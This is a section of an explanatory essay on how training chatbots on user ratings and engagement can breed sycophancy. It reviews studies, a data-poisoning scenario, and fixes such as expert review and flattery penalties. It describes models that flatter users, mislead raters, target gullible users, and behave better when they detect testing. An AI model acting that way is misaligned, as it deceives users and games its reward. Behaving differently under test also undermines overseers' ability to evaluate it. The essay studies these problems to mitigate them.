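These older experiments used small models and no real users. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated ratings don't represent most people, and that the setting about trying something harmful was unrealistic. They cite a study from about the same time by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions. The reason for the targeting doesn't depend on the size of the model, and a more capable model should be better at recognizing which users will reward which behavior.

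A model may also have more information about users than about paid raters. Raters are usually anonymous to the model, while users reveal a great deal in conversation, and many chatbots now remember earlier conversations. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta measured the effect of such information without any further training. They gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a message that invited wrongful agreement, and the rate of such agreement rose by 7 percentage points.

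### Rewarding longer conversations

A company can reward approval without a thumbs button by measuring how long people talk to a chatbot or how often they come back. Williams and colleagues note that training for such engagement suits companies' commercial interests. They cite 2023 work by Irvine and colleagues as one piece of evidence that developers already retrain chatbots on live users' reactions.

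Conversation length, used as a training signal, has a different bias from thumbs ratings. Suppose a woman asks whether to call her sister after a quarrel. One answer suggests a way to apologize, and she writes two messages before leaving to make the call. Another takes her side and asks what else her sister has done, and she writes 20 messages. If each message earns a point, the second answer earns ten times as many points and training favors it, even if she would have given both a thumbs-up.

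Return visits have a similar flaw. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that sycophantic models make people more dependent on them. Rewarding return visits would therefore reward that dependence. Long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to emphasize, is a better target only if the company asks people how things turned out instead of counting how often they come back.

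Williams and colleagues also trained a model to maximize ratings over conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, so harmful behavior did not increase significantly compared with conversations of one or two steps. This result is weak evidence about current systems, because developers have since learned to train models on much longer tasks, and the researchers expected manipulation to become more effective as these methods improved.

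### Whether people prefer flattery

Simulated users like whatever their designers tell them to like. For evidence about real people, researchers have searched existing preference data.

The best-known early study, Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, and crowdworkers also tended to choose more truthful answers.

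No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so agreement raised it from 50% to about 56% at most. A reward model would turn a 56% preference into a score gap of about 0.24. With β at 0.1, the formula above predicts that training on that gap alone would raise flattery from 10% of answers to 55%.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs and couldn't look anything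 up. A user who holds the belief would presumably be harder to persuade of the truth.

More recently, Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, so they first used an AI grader to classify whether each user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority view of three human labelers on 92% of 299 examples. They then applied the grader to three datasets: Anthropic's crowdworker choices, votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared answers to reveal differences in values.

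The table shows how often people preferred the more validating answer minus how often they preferred the less validating one, in percentage points.

| Type of claim | Anthropic crowdworkers | Arena voters | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
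| Contested claims about AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

Many pairs had two equally validating answers. In the rest, crowdworkers and Arena voters chose the more validating answer about 59% of the time, close to the invented 60% above. Much of that preference was justified, since people were often right. The worrying result is the 23.4-point gap for Arena voters when the moral claim was invalid. Those voters are the closest of the three groups to ordinary chatbot users, because they judge answers to their own requests. On Arena the gap also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when a lot did.

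However, Arena usually compares answers from different models, so a more validating answer may have won because it came from a better model. The three groups also saw different questions and received different instructions. The results therefore link the way a company collects preferences to how much those preferences favor flattery, but they don't show which part of the process is responsible.

### Flattery from other stages of training

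Optimizing for a reward model doesn't always increase sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, asked models to comment on poems after the user said "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". They measured how much more often the comments became warmer in the first case than in the second, a difference that would be zero for a model that judged only the poem.

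They had a model write up to 32 comments on each poem and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. With Starling's reward model, the gap shrank as the number of candidates grew, which contradicted what Sharma's team had reported. But Starling's language model, trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward model, was slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from. With a different reward model, UltraRM, choosing the highest-scoring comment widened the gap.

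Starling's reward model was trained only on AI-generated preferences, while UltraRM's data included human choices. This difference fits the idea that people's preference for agreement is part of the problem. Papadatos and Freedman also suggest that Starling's reward model, which was smaller, may have been too weak to learn to favor flattery. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues raised a broader challenge by testing three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Three tests measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it agrees with the user's stated opinions, and how often it flatters people who ask for advice. The table shows the average of the three models' published scores, in percent. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

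| Stage | Abandons correct answers | Agrees with opinions | Flatters in advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning to predict text | 67.8 | 71.7 | 47.2 |
| After learning to follow requests | 54.9 | 85.4 | 78.3 |
| After preference training | 52.3 | 88.5 | 78.6 |
| Final model | 52.1 | 92.9 | 78.4 |

Preference training barely changed the averages. It raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Two of the models also had a last stage that rewarded answers a computer can check, and OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most sharply in that stage, from 81.8% to 93.5%. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training text matter more than people's preferences.

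This is strong evidence against the popular view that RLHF alone makes chatbots flatter people, but weaker evidence that user ratings are safe. The preference training in these models used fixed collections of comparisons, not a reward based on thumbs ratings from millions of live users, like the one OpenAI added in 2025. Preferences could also enter earlier, when developers teach a model to follow requests. Some of the example answers used at that stage often come from older models, so a model could copy flattery that an older one had learned from ratings. Preference training also left most of the flattery in place. Sharma's team had argued in 2023 that a reward that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it.

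*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It measured how much reward models favored agreement, across different models and datasets, and found that this predicted whether training would make a model more or less sycophantic. On this account, the direction of preference training's effect depends on the data. Most of a chatbot's flattery may come from earlier training, but a single update that weights user feedback badly can still add more.

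### Whose approval the company records

Most people probably rarely press the thumbs buttons, and those who do may well be unusually pleased or annoyed. Suppose 10,000 people receive an honest correction, which satisfies 7,000 of them and annoys the other 3,000. If 1% of the satisfied people press thumbs-up and 4% of the annoyed people press thumbs-down, the company records 70 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down. That is an approval rate of 37% for an answer that satisfied 70% of its readers. A larger sample would not remove this bias, since the recorded rate would still be 37% with ten million readers.

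The data also lacks most conversations from people who opt out of training. If cautious people are both more likely to opt out and more likely to want blunt answers, blunt answers will look less popular in the remaining data than they are. A company could learn more about most users, who don't rate answers, by asking a random sample of users to rate one, though it would still miss those who declined.

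### A few hostile users

Some people give ratings they know are false, which researchers call feedback poisoning. Williams and colleagues list it among the reasons that user feedback can be unreliable. They also think users could, deliberately or by accident, train a model to behave harmfully only toward people with a certain profile.

Research on reward models and public voting sites generally finds that a small minority can have a disproportionate effect, as with the rigged votes on Arena. The 2% experiment involved no hostile users, but it shows that a small group of users can change how a model behaves in conversations like theirs, while its average behavior hardly changes.

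Chatbot users choose their own subjects, whereas reCAPTCHA assigned words to visitors at random, so a group of chatbot users can concentrate its ratings on one subject. Among a million ratings, 200 hostile ones make up only 0.02%, but if they all concern a rare subject with 300 other ratings, they make up 40% of the ratings on that subject. Companies can limit how much any one account counts and look for sudden changes within each subject as well as overall.

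### Checking and limiting users' ratings

A company could check user ratings against the judgment of paid experts. For example, it could have doctors judge a sample of the medical answers that users have rated, and discount the ratings wherever doctors and users consistently disagree. OpenAI has used expert judgment more directly. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped the company improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and that unsatisfactory answers fell by 65–80%. But experts are expensive, and it is not obvious who would be an expert on consoling letters or jokes.

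AI judges are cheaper, but they can reward flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favor agreement. When they trained a small model with scoring instructions that emphasized one of these values, it wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played the value down. Among values picked at random, some increased wrongful agreement and others reduced it. Because the team chose the 20 values for their likely effect, the result shows that the problem can happen but not how common it is.

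Another remedy is to limit the weight given to user ratings. This works when other signals clearly favor the honest answer, as in the earlier example, where the thumbs signal did damage only above 20% of the weight. If the other signals rate two answers equally, even a 1% weight on user ratings decides between them. A cap is therefore least useful for qualities that the other signals measure badly, such as tact, where companies have the most reason to consult users.

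A developer can also subtract points for flattery, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. Papadatos and Freedman trained a small classifier to recognize flattery from a reward model's internal activity and reduced the reward accordingly:

new reward = old reward − λ × sycophancy score,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Under this reward, choosing the highest-scoring comment made answers less sycophantic, whereas under UltraRM's original reward it made them more so. The score has to distinguish deserved agreement from flattery, or the model will learn to contradict people who are right.

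Flattery tests before release would probably have caught the GPT-4o update, whose behavior was obvious within days. They are less likely to catch a model that flatters only some users. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, public sycophancy tests showed no change after training in which 2% of users were gullible. A good test would include conversations like those used in training and vary the information the model has about the user. Even then, a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, and OpenAI lists test awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra.

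A company could also collect preferences from people who have agreed to give them. The annotators in Community Alignment, who knew that their job was to compare answers, showed almost no overall preference for validation. Their knowledge may not be the reason, since their questions and instructions also differed. But people who know that their choices will shape the model for others have a reason to pick the better answer rather than the one they enjoyed more. OpenAI's plan to let volunteers test models before release is a small step in this direction, though volunteers aren't typical users.

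### What real users can reveal

The argument for training on user feedback is that users know things that paid raters can't. A rater judges an email without knowing the person it is for, and a recipe without cooking it. The user finds out whether the email caused offense or the recipe failed. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that user feedback can also help a chatbot adapt to individual needs. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

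The GPT-4o episode also supports this case. Users' ratings probably helped cause the flattery, but users' reactions and OpenAI's own monitoring exposed it within two days, after the company's automated tests had missed it. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Paid raters working through prepared requests would probably not have revealed this.

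Companies can use people's ratings without assuming that each one is correct. For example, if many users give a thumbs-down to answers about grief, experts could read some of those conversations and decide whether the answers were unkind or just not what the users wanted to hear. Only the experts' decisions would go into training. This would cost more than using the ratings directly in the reward, and more people would read private conversations, so the company should explain the review beside the thumbs button.
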